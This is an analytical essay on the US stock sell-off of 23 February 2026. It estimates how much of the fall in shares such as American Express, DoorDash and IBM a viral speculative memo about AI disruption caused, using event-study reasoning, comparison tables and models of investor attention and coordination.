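Doubts about growth can lower a share price even more. If investors expect the software company's profit to grow by 3% a year instead of 6%, its price falls from $50 to $20, or from 50 times next year's profit to 20 times. The valuation of Morgan Stanley's basket of SaaS shares had fallen in a similar way. According to The Decoder, the basket traded in January at 18 times expected profits, against an average of more than 55 times over the previous decade. AI was not the only cause. *Are 'Old Economy' Stocks The Real AI Winners?* (Cingari, 2026) notes that interest rates were close to zero for much of the period after 2008, and that the shares that depended most on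 distant profits did especially well. Higher rates reduce what those profits are worth today.

### Tractors and hamburgers

Some of the money leaving software went into companies with factories, machines and vehicles. On 8 February, Josh Brown, who runs the investment adviser Ritholtz Wealth Management, named this trade HALO, for "heavy assets, low obsolescence". A rival can't build a railway or a tractor factory with a coding agent. On the evening the memo appeared, Semafor's *Wall Street's HALO trade ramps up* (2026) reported that investors were buying shares in companies such as McDonald's and John Deere.

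This reversed a preference that had lasted nearly two decades. Investors had favoured companies that owned little physical property because such companies tended to have higher profit margins. In January and February 2026 the tractor maker Deere, the delivery company FedEx and the oil services firm Baker Hughes each rose by more than 30%, according to Sherwood News' *Investors are piling into "heavy assets, low obsolescence" stocks* (2026).

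AI doesn't explain all of this either. Goldman Sachs also credited higher real interest rates, geopolitical tension and companies rebuilding their supply chains. HALO shares offered some protection against AI replacing companies, but not against the older fear that AI was a bubble. Deere and Caterpillar were selling equipment for building data centres, and GE Vernova was supplying turbines to power them, so Sherwood News warned that many HALO shares would fall if the AI boom faltered. Even the protection against replacement was unreliable. Many investors had considered transport "AI resistant" until the freight companies' shares fell.

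Semafor reported that investors in China, unlike those on Wall Street, were optimistic about technology shares and paid more attention to the companies that AI could help.

### An earlier viral warning

Citrini's memo was the second text about AI and jobs to spread widely that month. The first was an essay that Matt Shumer, who runs the AI start-up OthersideAI, posted on X on Tuesday 10 February. By Thursday morning X showed 73 million views for it, although QOSHE's *Guy Who Wrote Viral AI Post Wasn't Trying to Scare You* (2026) cautioned that X's view counts are not always reliable.

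*Something big is happening in AI* (Shumer, 2026) compared the moment to February 2020, when most people thought worries about a virus overseas were exaggerated. Shumer wrote that he could describe an app to an AI system, leave for four hours and come back to finished work, so he was no longer needed for the technical part of his job. He argued that workers in law, finance, medicine and other office professions would have the same experience, and said the people building AI expected this within one to five years. He advised readers to use the best paid models for an hour a day, build up savings and be careful about new debt.

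Like Citrini, Shumer denied making predictions, but he said he was describing what had already happened to people in technology rather than a fictional scenario. His account of his own work may be accurate, but it is weak evidence of how AI will affect nurses or lawyers. He also cited the $1 trillion fall in software shares as a sign of what was coming, although the fall showed only what investors feared.

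In their rebuttal, *Something big is happening in AI*, Chilson and Frazier (2026) agreed with Shumer that AI could complete complex tasks at record speed, but called the rest of his essay irresponsible. Shumer had predicted trouble for whole professions without naming companies that would lose, so investors had no obvious list of shares to sell until Citrini provided one twelve days later.

### Was the selling justified?

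Many analysts thought the selling was excessive. Matthew Palazola of Bloomberg Intelligence told Hughes that the new insurance tools would probably make brokers more productive rather than replace them. Devin Ryan, who covers wealth managers at the bank Citizens, saw little "fundamentally new" in Altruist's product and attributed the selling to "the market fragility on the topic", according to iTiger's *Wealth Management Stocks Take a Hit. Blame AI*. Christopher Kuhn of Benchmark thought big companies were unlikely to drop a major freight broker for SemiCab.

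But the selling was somewhat selective. Kuhn also noticed that freight brokers' shares were falling more than the rest of the transport sector, which makes sense if investors feared for intermediaries in particular. Ariel Rosa of Citigroup doubted that Algorhythm would be the company to disrupt freight, but told SupplyChainBrain that somebody eventually trying to do so "seems like a decently high probability". An investor who agreed could reasonably sell a little, but it is hard to see why a tiny company's announcement would raise that probability enough to justify a 15% fall in CH Robinson's shares in one day.

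Later research suggests how unusual these reactions were. In *The Cross-Section of Stock Returns and AI Exposure*, Borri, Liu and Tsyvinski (2026) ranked companies by how much their share prices tended to rise when AI use grew. In the five days around a major model release, companies at the top of the ranking beat those at the bottom by an average of 1.7%. Adjusting for other known patterns in share returns reduced the gap to 0.9% and weakened the statistical evidence for it. By comparison, the trucking index lost 6.6% in one day over a much smaller announcement.

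Some of the feared competitors were also potential partners. Law Gazette reported that on 24 February Anthropic showed how Thomson Reuters was using Anthropic's technology, and Thomson Reuters' shares gained 11%. That recovered only part of their 18% fall on 3 February, which would have taken a 22% gain to reverse.

The other main objection was that businesses were adopting AI slowly. Edwards reported that economists at Pantheon Macroeconomics had found little effect on jobs by December in the industries most likely to be affected. Brad Lightcap, OpenAI's chief operating officer, acknowledged in February that AI had not yet really entered companies' everyday processes. Heath Terry, who leads technology research at Citi, told ThinkAdvisor that investors were wrongly "extrapolating the success in coding out to everything else". Programmers take up new tools early and can usually test code by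 running it, whereas a client may not discover for years that legal advice was bad.

Borri and colleagues found that agents' share of AI use on OpenRouter rose from almost nothing in 2024 to about half by April 2026. But OpenRouter, a service that gives customers access to hundreds of models, handles only about 2% of the world's AI use, and its customers are probably more likely than most AI users to be software developers. The figure therefore fits Terry's view that coding was well ahead of other work.

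## Which prices fell, and how much of the fall was due to the memo?

On Monday 23 February 2026, the Dow Jones Industrial Average, an index of 30 large US companies, lost 821.91 points, or 1.7%. The S&P 500 lost 1.0% and the Nasdaq composite 1.1%, according to WTOP's *How major US stock indexes fared Monday, 2/23/2026* (2026). Horner (2026), in *Dow Drops 821 Points on AI, Tariff Concerns*, called it the Dow's worst day in over a month. The losses were mostly in particular shares, several of which fell five to ten times as far as the market.

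The Dow's headline fall of 800 points exaggerates how widely the selling spread. The Dow adds up its members' share prices, regardless of company size, so a $1 fall in any of them takes about six points off the index. IBM fell by $33.78 and American Express by $24.94, according to the closing report *Stock Market Update* (2026). Together they took roughly 350 points off the index, more than two-fifths of the total. American Express is one of the companies hurt in the memo's scenario, but IBM doesn't appear in the memo.

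Meanwhile, 27% of stocks rose, according to TheStreet Pro's *Global Intelligence Crisis Takes the Market Down*. Makers of household staples gained 1.5% as a group, and healthcare companies gained 1.2%. Even in payments, one of the worst-hit industries, PayPal rose more than 5% because Bloomberg had reported that several companies might want to buy it, according to Barchart's *Stocks Finish Sharply Lower on Trade Uncertainty and AI Disruption Fears*.

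### The closing record

For most of the companies in dispute, at least one report gives an exact closing figure. Trading Economics' *Wall Street Slumps on AI Angst and Tariff Turmoil* (2026) gives figures for Visa and Mastercard, and Newswav's *Doomsday AI report goes viral* gives one for DoorDash. *Taleb, Citrini fuel AI scare trade as IBM drops most in 25 years*, by Vlastelica and Ford, gives only a minimum for Blackstone.

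| Company | Fall on 23 February | In the memo? | Other news that could explain the fall | Source of the figure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DoorDash | 6.6% | Yes | None reported | Newswav |
| Uber | More than 4% | Yes | None reported | Barchart |
| American Express | 7.2% | Yes | None reported | *Stock Market Update* |
| Capital One | 8.8% | Yes | None reported | *Stock Market Update* |
| Mastercard | 5.8% | Yes | None reported | Trading Economics |
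| Visa | 4.5% | Yes | None reported | Trading Economics |
| KKR | 8.9% | Yes | Trouble at a rival lender, Blue Owl | *Stock Market Update* |
| Blackstone | At least 6% | Yes | Trouble at Blue Owl | Vlastelica and Ford |
| Monday.com | More than 7% | Yes | A bank stopped recommending the shares | Barchart |
| Salesforce, ServiceNow | More than 3% each | Yes | Anthropic's new tools | Barchart |
| IBM | 13.1% | No | Anthropic's COBOL announcement | *Stock Market Update* |
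| Datadog | 11.3% | No | Anthropic's new tools | *Stock Market Update* |
| CrowdStrike | 9.9% | No | Anthropic's security tool | *Stock Market Update* |
| Zscaler | More than 9% | No | Anthropic's security tool | Newswav |

Reports differ on some of these numbers. Barchart puts CrowdStrike's fall at more than 10%, and City AM puts IBM's at 13.2%. Trading Economics reports in one place that the Dow closed down 883 points, which conflicts with the percentage it gives elsewhere. The largest gap is for Mastercard, where Fintool (2026) reports a fall of only 3.7%. Fintool probably took its prices before the close, because its figures for American Express and a fund of software shares don't match closing prices either.

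### The rebound

The S&P 500 rose 0.8% on Tuesday 24 February, recovering about three-quarters of Monday's loss. The worst-hit shares recovered much less. Rennison (2026), in *Bleak research report stokes AI debate on Wall Street*, reported gains of 3% for IBM and 1.5% for Datadog, so IBM recovered about a fifth of its fall and Datadog about an eighth. Expedia, the travel booking company, did better, gaining 5% on Tuesday after dropping 7.4% on Monday.

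*AI Agents in Financial Markets* (Gong, 2026) has the most useful evidence for Wednesday the 25th, an event study that covers the two days together. Sixteen banks, insurers and payment companies gained 0.26% relative to a group of large software and technology companies. Eight IT companies, including IBM, lost another 0.92%. Monday's losers therefore neither recovered nor kept falling relative to big software.

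A quick rebound may suggest that the selling was a mistake. *Buy the Rumor, Sell the News* (2026) found that share prices tend to keep moving in the same direction after news containing hard numbers about a company's business, but tend to reverse after softer news. A fictional memo is very soft news, and Expedia's two days of trading fit this pattern. But two days are too few to distinguish a reversal from ordinary noise, and the S&P 500 would also have rebounded if investors had become less worried about tariffs.

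### The other reasons to sell

On Friday 20 February, the Supreme Court struck down President Trump's global "reciprocal" tariffs. He responded with a 10% tariff under a different law, which allows it for 150 days, and raised the rate to 15% over the weekend. On Monday morning he threatened further tariffs on countries that tried to reopen their trade deals, hours after reports that the EU was pausing approval of its deal. WTOP put the tariffs first in its explanation of Monday's fall, and Barchart said they had set off the selling while "AI jitters" added to it. Investors also faced a possible US strike on Iran, which Trump had said on Friday he was considering.

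Tariffs can explain why shares in general fell, and why shares in some importers fell further. Williams-Sonoma, which sells furniture and kitchenware, lost 6.0%, and the clothing company lululemon lost 4.9%. Tariffs are a less convincing explanation for the fall in card companies' shares. Nike, which depends on foreign factories, lost about half as much as American Express, which imports little.

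IBM's 13% drop, its biggest in a day since 2000, has an obvious cause of its own. On Monday, Anthropic wrote in a blog post that Claude Code could help modernise COBOL, an old programming language that banks and governments still use. COBOL runs mainly on IBM's machines, so customers who could cheaply rewrite their old programs might no longer need those machines. City AM, Barchart and *Stock Market Update* tied the drop to the post.

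CrowdStrike and Zscaler sell protection against hackers. Anthropic had announced its security tool on the Friday, so investors had a reason to sell both shares before Citrini published the memo. The cause of the fall in Datadog, which sells software for monitoring other software, is less clear. *Stock Market Update* attributed it to renewed fear of AI in general, whereas Barchart linked it to the memo.

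The previous week, the *Financial Times* had reported that Blue Owl, a private credit lender mentioned in the memo, was restricting withdrawals from a fund. Shares in KKR and Blackstone had already fallen on that report, according to *Stock Market Update*. The bank Jefferies stopped recommending the software companies Monday.com, Workday and DocuSign, citing "more persistent risk and negative sentiment" from fears about AI. Nassim Taleb, who wrote *The Black Swan*, warned investors to expect bankruptcies in the software industry.

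Commentators disagreed about how much of the fall the memo caused. TheStreet Pro published one article that called the memo the "primary reason" for the selling and another, *More Than Citrini Beyond Cybersecurity and What to Do Now*, that focused on what AI might do to companies that depend on COBOL. City AM wrote that the memo was not the only cause, and Rennison called it one factor in a "modest decline". None of this is strong evidence, because most commentators inferred the cause from the fact that the memo and the falls came together. Sosnick (2026) was unusually frank about this in *Mr. Market's Malign Mood*, writing on Monday that the memo "is said to be" the immediate cause and that he had never heard of Citrini before that day and had only read news articles about its report.

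### What happened during the day

Sosnick's article is also useful because he posted it at 12:56 p.m., while the market was still falling. Futures, which let investors bet on the index while the stock exchange is closed, had fallen enough overnight to erase Friday's gains, then partly recovered. The S&P 500 opened almost flat and rose briefly. Then, by his account, fears about AI pushed down software shares and then financial ones.

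Both the memo and the 15% tariff were public before the market opened, so investors who had already made up their minds about either could have sold immediately. The market opened flat, which suggests that much of the selling came from something that developed during the day. That might have been the COBOL post, Trump's new threats, or the memo itself, as more investors heard about it and noticed others selling.

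American Express shares were at or near their low for the day by early afternoon. At 1:30 p.m. they were down 7.5%, slightly more than at the close, according to *Stock Market Update*. The Dow was down 658 points at that time and then lost another 164. The late selling therefore had little to do with American Express, and perhaps little to do with the fears specific to it.

If minute-by-minute prices showed that IBM's shares began to slide within minutes of Anthropic's post, it would be hard to attribute the fall to anything else. But even prices that detailed could not cleanly separate the memo's effect on Monday from that of the tariff increase, because both came out over a weekend, when the stock market was closed.

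### Did it matter whether Citrini named a company?

Some reports did not clearly distinguish the companies named in the memo from those it didn't name. Small wrote that many stocks "named in the report" had tanked, then immediately mentioned Datadog, CrowdStrike, Zscaler and IBM, none of which appear in the memo. Newswav listed the two groups separately.

The mix-up hides the fact that the companies Citrini never mentioned fell further than three that it did. DoorDash, American Express and Mastercard, which the memo names, fell by an average of 6.5%, about 5.5 percentage points more than the S&P 500. The four companies that Small added fell by about 11%, or 10 points more than the index. So a share could fall a long way that Monday for reasons other than the memo.

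Concluding that the memo had no effect would still be a mistake. Reporters picked out IBM and Datadog because they had the largest falls in the S&P 500 and the Nasdaq 100, respectively. Any group chosen for its large losses will look terrible. Citrini chose its companies before the fall, which makes them a fairer group, but reporters also picked the most dramatic cases from that group.

Apollo fell at least 4% and Blue Owl fell 3.4%. Together with the companies in the table, they make thirteen that are harmed in the memo's scenario, leaving out a few others such as Asana, Synchrony and Brookfield. All thirteen fell by more than 3%, and the average fall was at least 5.5%. The falls were remarkably consistent, given that more than a quarter of all stocks rose that day.

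But were they falling because they were in the memo, or because of the business they were in? Comparing each with similar companies that Citrini did not name helps here:

| Business | Named in the memo | Not named |
|---|---|---|
| Software | Salesforce and ServiceNow, more than 3% each | A fund of software shares, 4.7% |
| Private credit | KKR, 8.9%; Apollo, at least 4%; Blue Owl, 3.4% | Ares, 7.0% |
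| Lending to consumers | Capital One, 8.8%; American Express, 7.2% | Citigroup, 4.5%; JPMorgan Chase, 4.2%; Bank of America, 3.8% |
| Travel booking | None | Expedia, 7.4% |

Being named in the memo made no visible difference for software companies. Salesforce and ServiceNow fell between 3% and 4%, according to Barchart's groupings, which was less than the software fund fell. The results in private credit are mixed. Lenders were the only group in which the named companies clearly did worse, and even that comparison is imperfect, because a company that depends on credit cards is more exposed to a drop in consumer spending than a bank with many other businesses.

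Expedia shows why this kind of comparison can't measure the memo's full effect. Citrini described AI agents taking over travel booking without naming any travel company, but an investor who believed that part could easily have thought of Expedia. If investors sold Expedia for that reason, the memo also pushed down companies it didn't name, and subtracting their falls from those of the named companies would hide part of its influence. But the casino company MGM Resorts fell 6.9% on the same day, so Expedia's drop may have been part of wider selling of travel and leisure shares.

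The best evidence that the memo contributed to the fall is that the selling reached industries that earlier AI scares had mostly spared. Sosnick listed Visa, Mastercard, Capital One and JPMorgan as the latest to fall, after software companies, insurance brokers, wealth managers and freight companies. Nobody announced an AI product for delivering meals or replacing credit cards that day. *Stock Market Update* attributed the falls in American Express and Capital One to fear that AI would slow spending by people with high incomes. This was the memo's argument, and it was rather unusual, because most investors worried about AI had been thinking about which companies it might compete with, not whose customers it might put out of work. DoorDash's co-founder Andy Fang evidently thought the memo mattered too, since he responded to it on X, writing that the industry would "need to adapt".

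### What an event study can add

Economists have a standard method for this sort of problem. An event study compares a share's return around some piece of news with the return it would probably have had anyway. The difference is the abnormal return:

abnormal return = R − (α + β × Rₘ)

R is the share's actual return on the day, and Rₘ is the return of a benchmark, such as the S&P 500. α and β come from an earlier, normal period. β is how far the share usually moves when the benchmark moves by 1%, and α is its usual return on a day when the benchmark doesn't move. To cover several days, economists add up the daily abnormal returns.

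If American Express has an α of zero and a β of 1.2, it should have fallen about 1.25% when the S&P 500 fell 1.04%. It fell 7.20%, so its abnormal return was about −6%. The abnormal return halves to about −3% if the benchmark is instead the Dow Jones U.S. Bank Index, with a β of 1. That index lost 4.26% the same day, according to TheStreet Pro.

The second figure is better if the banks fell because of tariffs, since it removes a loss unrelated to the memo. But if they fell because of the memo, it subtracts part of the effect we want to measure. Brattle's *How Spillover Effects Can Skew AI Securities Class Actions* (2026) warns of the same difficulty with AI announcements, which often move the shares of companies in other industries, including some that an economist might have wanted to use for comparison.

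The other problem is that several things happened at once, which no choice of benchmark can fix. The textbook chapter *Event Studies* lists the absence of other news among the method's basic conditions. That condition fails badly for 23 February, so an event study can show only that prices moved unusually during the period studied.

### Gong's study of 31 companies

Gong, at University College London, studied how investors reacted to news about what AI agents could do, particularly with old software. The study covers 31 companies and doesn't mention the memo. Eight of the companies, including IBM, Accenture and Oracle, sell services connected with ageing computer systems. Sixteen are banks, insurers and payments companies that may rely on such systems. The last seven, which serve as the benchmark, are Microsoft, Amazon, ServiceNow, Salesforce, Adobe, Intuit and Snowflake.

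Gong estimated each company's normal behaviour from roughly the 120th to the 20th trading day before the event, then added up abnormal returns around 24 February. The main results cover the 23rd to the 25th, but Gong also reports figures for the 24th and 25th alone. Because the returns simply add up, subtracting one from the other gives the result for the 23rd:

| Group | 23–25 February | 24–25 February only | Implied for 23 February |
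|---|---|---|---|
| Eight service companies | −6.39% | −0.92% | −5.47% |
| Sixteen financial companies | −2.61% | +0.26% | −2.87% |

Almost all of the fall happened on the 23rd, when investors had the memo, the tariffs and the COBOL post to react to. Gong attributes the pattern to Anthropic's disclosures. This is plausible for the service companies, because if AI can rewrite old programs, there is less work for the people paid to maintain them.

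Anthropic's post is a less plausible explanation for the fall in the financial companies' shares. As Gong points out, a bank stuck with a COBOL system might benefit if the system became cheaper to replace. Yet these companies lost nearly 3% relative to the benchmark on the day of the post. The memo is a more natural explanation for at least some of them. American Express and Capital One are among the sixteen, and their falls alone lowered the group's average return on the 23rd by a full percentage point. But it would be a mistake to blame the memo for the whole fall, since tariffs were also weighing on the banks.

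Gong also scored each company by how often its official filings used terms such as "mainframe" and "legacy code". The score had no clear effect on how far a company's shares fell, which counts against the simple explanation that investors sold the companies most tied to old COBOL systems. Service companies did seem to fall further, by an extra 2.6 points, but that result narrowly misses the usual standard of statistical significance. Together, the score and the type of business explained only about 17% of the variation between companies.

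Gong's benchmark of seven companies is a serious weakness. On the 23rd, Microsoft fell 3.2% and Amazon 2.3%, and Barchart gives minimum figures for the falls in four of the other five. Those six fell by at least 3.4% on average, more than three times as much as the S&P 500. Two of the seven, ServiceNow and Salesforce, are also in the memo. Trading volume in the seven companies rose almost as much as it did in the eight service companies, so they were not an unaffected comparison group. The falls in Gong's other two groups would look larger if measured against the whole market.

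The sample is also small. Gong's margin of error for the eight service companies implies a range of roughly −9% to −4% for the three days. That range is probably too narrow, because it treats the companies as eight independent pieces of evidence. If investors sold Accenture because IBM was falling, the two declines count as only one. Gong presents the exercise as exploratory, which seems fair.

### Why turbulent periods mislead

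These problems are common. Goldsmith-Pinkham and Lyu (2025) argue in *Causal Inference in Financial Event Studies* that the formula for expected returns is almost always wrong to some degree, and that more data doesn't remove the resulting errors. They found the bias was worst in volatile periods, over long windows, and when the timing of the event depends on market conditions.

Volatility matters because an error in a share's β distorts the abnormal return more when the benchmark moves further. Suppose an economist sets β at 1.0 when it should be 1.5. If the benchmark falls 0.2% that day, the mistake adds only 0.1 points to the abnormal return. If the benchmark falls 3.4%, as Gong's roughly did, the mistake adds 1.7 points, more than half of the effect that Gong's figures imply for the financial companies.

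In February 2026, individual shares were volatile even though the S&P 500 was calm. Barclays analysts quoted by Rennison noted that the index had stayed within a 2.7% range for six weeks, one of its calmest spells in a century, while individual shares had moved nearly seven times as much on average. The index made the period look unusually good for an event study, but it was unusually bad for studying single companies.

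Goldsmith-Pinkham and Lyu still consider the traditional method reliable over short windows when the timing of the event is random. The window here is short enough, but the timing was not random. Citrini wrote about AI after weeks of AI-related selling, and investors probably passed the memo around because they were already nervous, so some of these shares might have dropped that week even without the memo.

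As an alternative, the two economists recommend building a portfolio of other shares that had closely tracked the company's before the event, and using it to estimate how the company's shares would have moved without the event. This avoids relying on a simple formula, but it still requires shares that the event did not affect. On 23 February, it would have been hard to find a good stand-in for American Express that was not also falling because of AI.

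As of early December 2026, nobody appears to have published an event study of the memo itself. Borri and colleagues studied AI model releases, and Gong studied Anthropic's announcements. A study of the memo could at least cover every company the memo mentions, not only those that made the news, and compare them with several benchmarks.

### How much to blame on the memo

The memo was probably the main reason DoorDash and American Express fell. Neither had other bad news, and both fell much further than their industries. American Express lost about 3 percentage points more than bank shares and about 6 more than the S&P 500, so the memo probably caused about 3 to 6 points of its 7.2% fall. DoorDash fell 4.4 points more than its group of consumer companies and 5.6 more than the S&P 500. Without the memo, its shares would most likely still have fallen that Monday, but by an ordinary amount.

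The same is probably true of Mastercard, Capital One and Uber, though this is less certain. Visa is a weaker case because its 4.5% fall was barely larger than the big banks' falls.

The memo may well have added to the fall in shares of KKR, Blackstone and the other private lenders, but investors were already selling them because of worries about Blue Owl and the lenders' own loans to software companies. There is no good way to tell how much of the fall was due to the memo.

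The memo probably had little effect on software shares. The software companies it named fell no further than the rest of the industry, which had been sliding for weeks, and Anthropic had just given investors two new reasons to sell. IBM would almost certainly have fallen sharply without the memo. Anthropic's security tool explains the falls in CrowdStrike and Zscaler at least as well as the memo does.

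The memo probably caused less than half of the S&P 500's 1.04% fall, and possibly much less. DoorDash, Uber, American Express, Capital One, Mastercard, Visa, KKR and Blackstone together make up only about 3% of the index by value. Even if the memo caused the entire fall in these companies' share prices, that would account for a little under 0.2 percentage points of the index's fall. To have caused more than that, the memo would also have to be responsible for much of the selling of shares in banks and large technology companies, which investors had other reasons to sell that day.

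## How can a labelled story move prices when it reports no new facts?

The memo probably took 3 to 6 percentage points off American Express's share price in a day, though it contained no new information about the company. Krugman was sure that the scenario doesn't make economic sense, but he separately asked why a speculative essay that "brought no new facts to the table" rattled financial markets.

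Investors may have decided that a bad future was somewhat more likely than they had thought. They may have noticed a risk that had long been visible, sold because they expected others to sell, or got carried away by a well-told story. These could all have happened at once, but each would have affected prices differently, so the sell-off offers some evidence about which ones mattered.

### How the memo spread

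Citrini posted the memo at 2:22 p.m. New York time on the Sunday, about 19 hours before the stock market opened. At 11:30 the next morning, Lichtenberg was already calling it viral. Michael Burry, who became famous for betting against US mortgages before the 2008 crisis, commented on it, and it appeared on newspaper front pages.

Ruohang Feng, introducing his adaptation of Citrini and Shah's *The 2028 Global Intelligence Crisis*, wrote that the original had reportedly drawn more than 20 million views on X. Baseline Crypto's *Is the global intelligence crisis a crypto opportunity* put the figure at over 22 million, though neither is a strong source.

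On the Wednesday, Bloomberg's *Wall Street Doesn’t Know What to Think About AI Anymore* (2026) suggested that this might be the first market dip partly caused by "a self-published work of fiction". By Thursday the trading firm Citadel Securities had published a rebuttal, as Lichtenberg's *Citadel Securities demolishes viral AI doomsday essay* (2026) reported. Rebuttals probably helped the memo spread, because a critic has to retell the story to attack it. Muse by Clios' *A Blog Post From the 'Near Future' Offers Lessons for Today's Storytellers* makes this point from an advertising perspective.

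### A small rise in the odds

Since a share price averages over possible futures, even a small rise in the odds of a bad one should lower it. Let V be what a share would be worth if the scenario were certain not to happen, d the fraction of that value lost if it does happen, and p its probability. Then:

price = V × (1 − p × d)

When p changes, the price changes by:

−(change in p) × d ÷ (1 − p × d)

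Suppose the scenario would cut DoorDash's value by 60%, and investors raise their estimate of its probability from 5% to 15%. The shares should then fall by 0.10 × 0.60 ÷ (1 − 0.05 × 0.60), or 6.2%. They fell 6.6%, but the match doesn't confirm these assumptions, because other numbers fit about as well. A 30% loss and a rise in probability from 5% to 25% give a fall of 6.1%.

The S&P 500 allows a better check because Citrini gave a figure for its fall. In the memo, the index drops 38%, from a peak of nearly 8,000 to about 4,960. An investor on 20 February would lose 28% in that scenario, because the index was then at about 6,900 and they had not yet made the gains up to 8,000.

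If investors initially gave the scenario a 5% probability, the whole of Monday's 1.04% fall would imply that they raised it by about 3.7 percentage points. (Using a 38% loss by mistake would give 2.7.) If they were considering the memo's worse ending, with the index at 3,500, the loss would be 49% and the implied rise only 2.1 points. The memo probably caused less than half of Monday's fall, so the real change was probably modest, at under two points in either case.

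But such a small change can't explain the fall in American Express's share price. If the probability of the scenario rises by two points, even a company that the scenario would wipe out should lose only about 2%. American Express seems to have lost more than that because of the memo, and nobody thinks the scenario would make its shares worthless.

Investors most likely gave higher odds to something much narrower than the full crisis, perhaps that AI agents will avoid card fees or that well-paid cardholders will lose their jobs and spend less. Either would hurt American Express, even without a crash in life insurance or mortgages. This is also the more reasonable way to read the memo, since the first few steps of a scenario are always at least as likely as the whole scenario.

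American Express shares fell the most, followed by Mastercard and then Visa. The memo had them in the same order, so investors may have been trading on the details of its argument. However, American Express also lends to its customers, which Visa and Mastercard don't, so its shares would probably fall further in any scare about consumers.

Citrini had described this kind of repricing eleven days earlier, in a post called *Atoms vs Bits*. It argued that AI agents had brought down software companies' shares without needing to damage their business: "The threat of a threat was enough to reprice them." It joked that a marketplace which AI might "maybe" threaten was now worth 30% less. By the formula above, if investors had previously seen no risk, a 50% chance of losing 60% of the company's value would produce a 30% fall. That is a high probability for a "maybe", so either investors thought the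 danger was quite likely or they were overreacting.

The formula also ignores that investors would miss a dollar lost in a crisis more than any other dollar, because they would be poorer. *Hedging the Singularity* (Chen, 2026) models how large this effect can be. (Chen, an economist at the Federal Reserve Board, wrote the outline and the tests, and AI agents produced most of the paper.) In the model, there is a small chance each year that AI leaps ahead, raising total consumption by half but cutting the typical investor's by a quarter. The gains go to the owners of private AI companies, whose shares the public can't buy.

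With the risk aversion that Chen assumes, an extra dollar is worth about 3.2 times as much to someone whose consumption has dropped by a quarter (0.75⁻⁴). Investors therefore act roughly as if the leap were three times as likely as it is. Leaving out the risk of human extinction, which the model also covers, the effects on share prices are large:

| Yearly chance of the leap | Price of AI shares, as a multiple of dividends | Price of other shares, as a multiple of dividends |
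|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 10.4 | 9.8 |
| 0.5% | 15.5 | 11.1 |
| 1% | 26.5 | 13.3 |

If investors weighted Citrini's crisis in the same way, the rise in probability needed to explain the fall in the index would be about a third as large. But the model does not explain the sell-off itself, because in the model other companies' shares also rise as the leap becomes more likely. Their dividends grow by a fifth after the leap, and investors who fear it want assets that will still pay them afterwards. In the memo, by contrast, the losing companies' profits disappear.

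### Old facts, new attention

Standard theory holds that a stock's price already reflects public facts, so repeating one should not move it. *Contagious Speculation and a Cure for Cancer* (2001), by Gur Huberman and Tomer Regev, describes the best-known counterexample, the biotechnology company EntreMed. On Sunday, 3 May 1998, the *New York Times* ran a front-page article about the company's promising cancer research. *Nature* and the *Times* had reported the same findings more than five months earlier. EntreMed's shares had closed at about $12 on Friday. They opened at $85 on Monday, closed near $52, and were still above $30 three weeks later.

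The EntreMed case involved one small company and a true *Times* article, but it shows that investors can overlook public information until somebody presents it well. Citrini similarly linked card fees, software loans and the spending of high earners in a single chain, and named specific companies. Specialists already knew about each of these topics, but few investors follow both Mastercard's fees and the rules for life insurers in Iowa.

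Naming losers seems to have mattered more than the size of the audience. Matt Shumer's essay, which named none, drew more than three times as many views on X as the memo, yet nobody has linked it to a fall in particular shares. Investors had plenty of other AI news to react to that week, so this comparison is only suggestive.

*The Reaction of Financial Markets to the Releases of DeepSeek R1 and Kimi K3* (Taboga, 2026) compares how investors traded on public facts about two Chinese AI models. DeepSeek released R1 on 20 January 2025. It performed about as well as OpenAI's best reasoning model and cost far less, at $2.19 per million tokens of output against $60 for OpenAI's o1-preview. This was public on the first day, but share prices moved mainly between Friday 24 and Monday 27 January, after adoption figures and outside analyses had circulated. By contrast, investors reacted almost at once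 when Moonshot AI released Kimi K3 on 16 July 2026.

| | DeepSeek R1 | Kimi K3 |
|---|---|---|
| Reaction | About a week after release | Almost immediate |
| S&P 500 | −1.5% | −1.5% |
| Nasdaq 100 | −3.0% | −3.1% |
| Nvidia | −17.0% | −4.6% |
| Largest fall in the comparison | Nvidia, −17.0% | Zhipu AI, a Chinese rival, −35.1% |

In January 2025, investors needed an explanation of why a cheap chatbot was bad news for Nvidia. The argument was that if good models cost so little to train and run, AI companies would buy fewer chips. By July 2026, investors had already been through a similar episode. Kimi K3 was also a simpler case. It cost roughly half as much as the leading American models rather than a small fraction, and the companies most obviously threatened were other labs selling similar models.

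Taboga calls these returns descriptive. Companies were reporting earnings in both periods, and in July 2026 investors were also reacting to renewed fighting between the US and Iran. Two cases also can't establish a rule. But the delay in 2025 suggests that the explanation moved prices at least as much as the release did. Citrini supplied such an explanation, linking tools already on sale to a list of shares.

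The explanation can also be wrong. R1's price and performance were real, but investors took them to mean that demand for AI chips would fall, and that story took 17% off Nvidia's share price in one trading day. According to Taboga, demand did not fall in the eighteen months after R1.

Attention doesn't determine whether a share rises or falls, or by how much. In the study of Anthropic's announcements, Gong also measured unusual trading volume, on a logarithmic scale where zero is normal. It reached 0.73 for the companies that service old computer systems, 0.70 for the large software and technology companies, and 0.37 for banks, insurers and payment companies. Investors gave the first two groups about equal attention, but the service companies' shares fell much further.

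### Selling without believing

A trader may sell because of a story she thinks is nonsense if she expects other traders to sell. In *The General Theory* (1936), John Maynard Keynes compared professional investing to a newspaper competition in which readers pick the prettiest faces from a hundred photographs. The prize goes to whoever comes closest to the average choice, so a sensible player ignores her own taste and tries to guess what the others will choose, knowing that they are doing the same.

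Suppose a trader thinks Citrini's scenario has a 5% chance of happening, the same as she thought the week before. She also thinks there is a one-in-three chance that other readers will push DoorDash down by 6% on Monday, and that otherwise the price will stay where it is. She therefore expects to lose 2% if she holds the shares. Selling and buying back later costs much less than that, so she sells.

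Stephen Morris and Hyun Song Shin built a model of this problem in *Social Value of Public Information* (2002). Each investor has a private estimate of what something is worth, and everybody also sees the same public signal. Investors want to be close to the truth, but also close to one another. The share of an investor's decision that rests on the public signal is:

α ÷ (α + (1 − r) × β)

Here α is the reliability of the public signal, β is the reliability of the private estimate, and r, between 0 and 1, is how much investors care about matching one another. Suppose the private estimate is four times as reliable as the public signal. If investors don't care what others do, the public signal gets a weight of 20%, as its reliability warrants. If r is 0.75, the weight rises to 50%, because investors rely more on the weaker source when they know everyone else has seen it.

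A memo with millions of views is about as public as a signal can be. But if a public signal contains no information, α is zero and the formula gives it no weight, no matter how much investors care about what others do. So some investors must have thought they learned something from the memo about what companies were worth. Investors' guesses about each other could then have magnified the effect.

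Some of the evidence fits this explanation. The selling built up during Monday rather than all coming at the open, and some professionals, such as Steve Sosnick, knew the memo only through news coverage.

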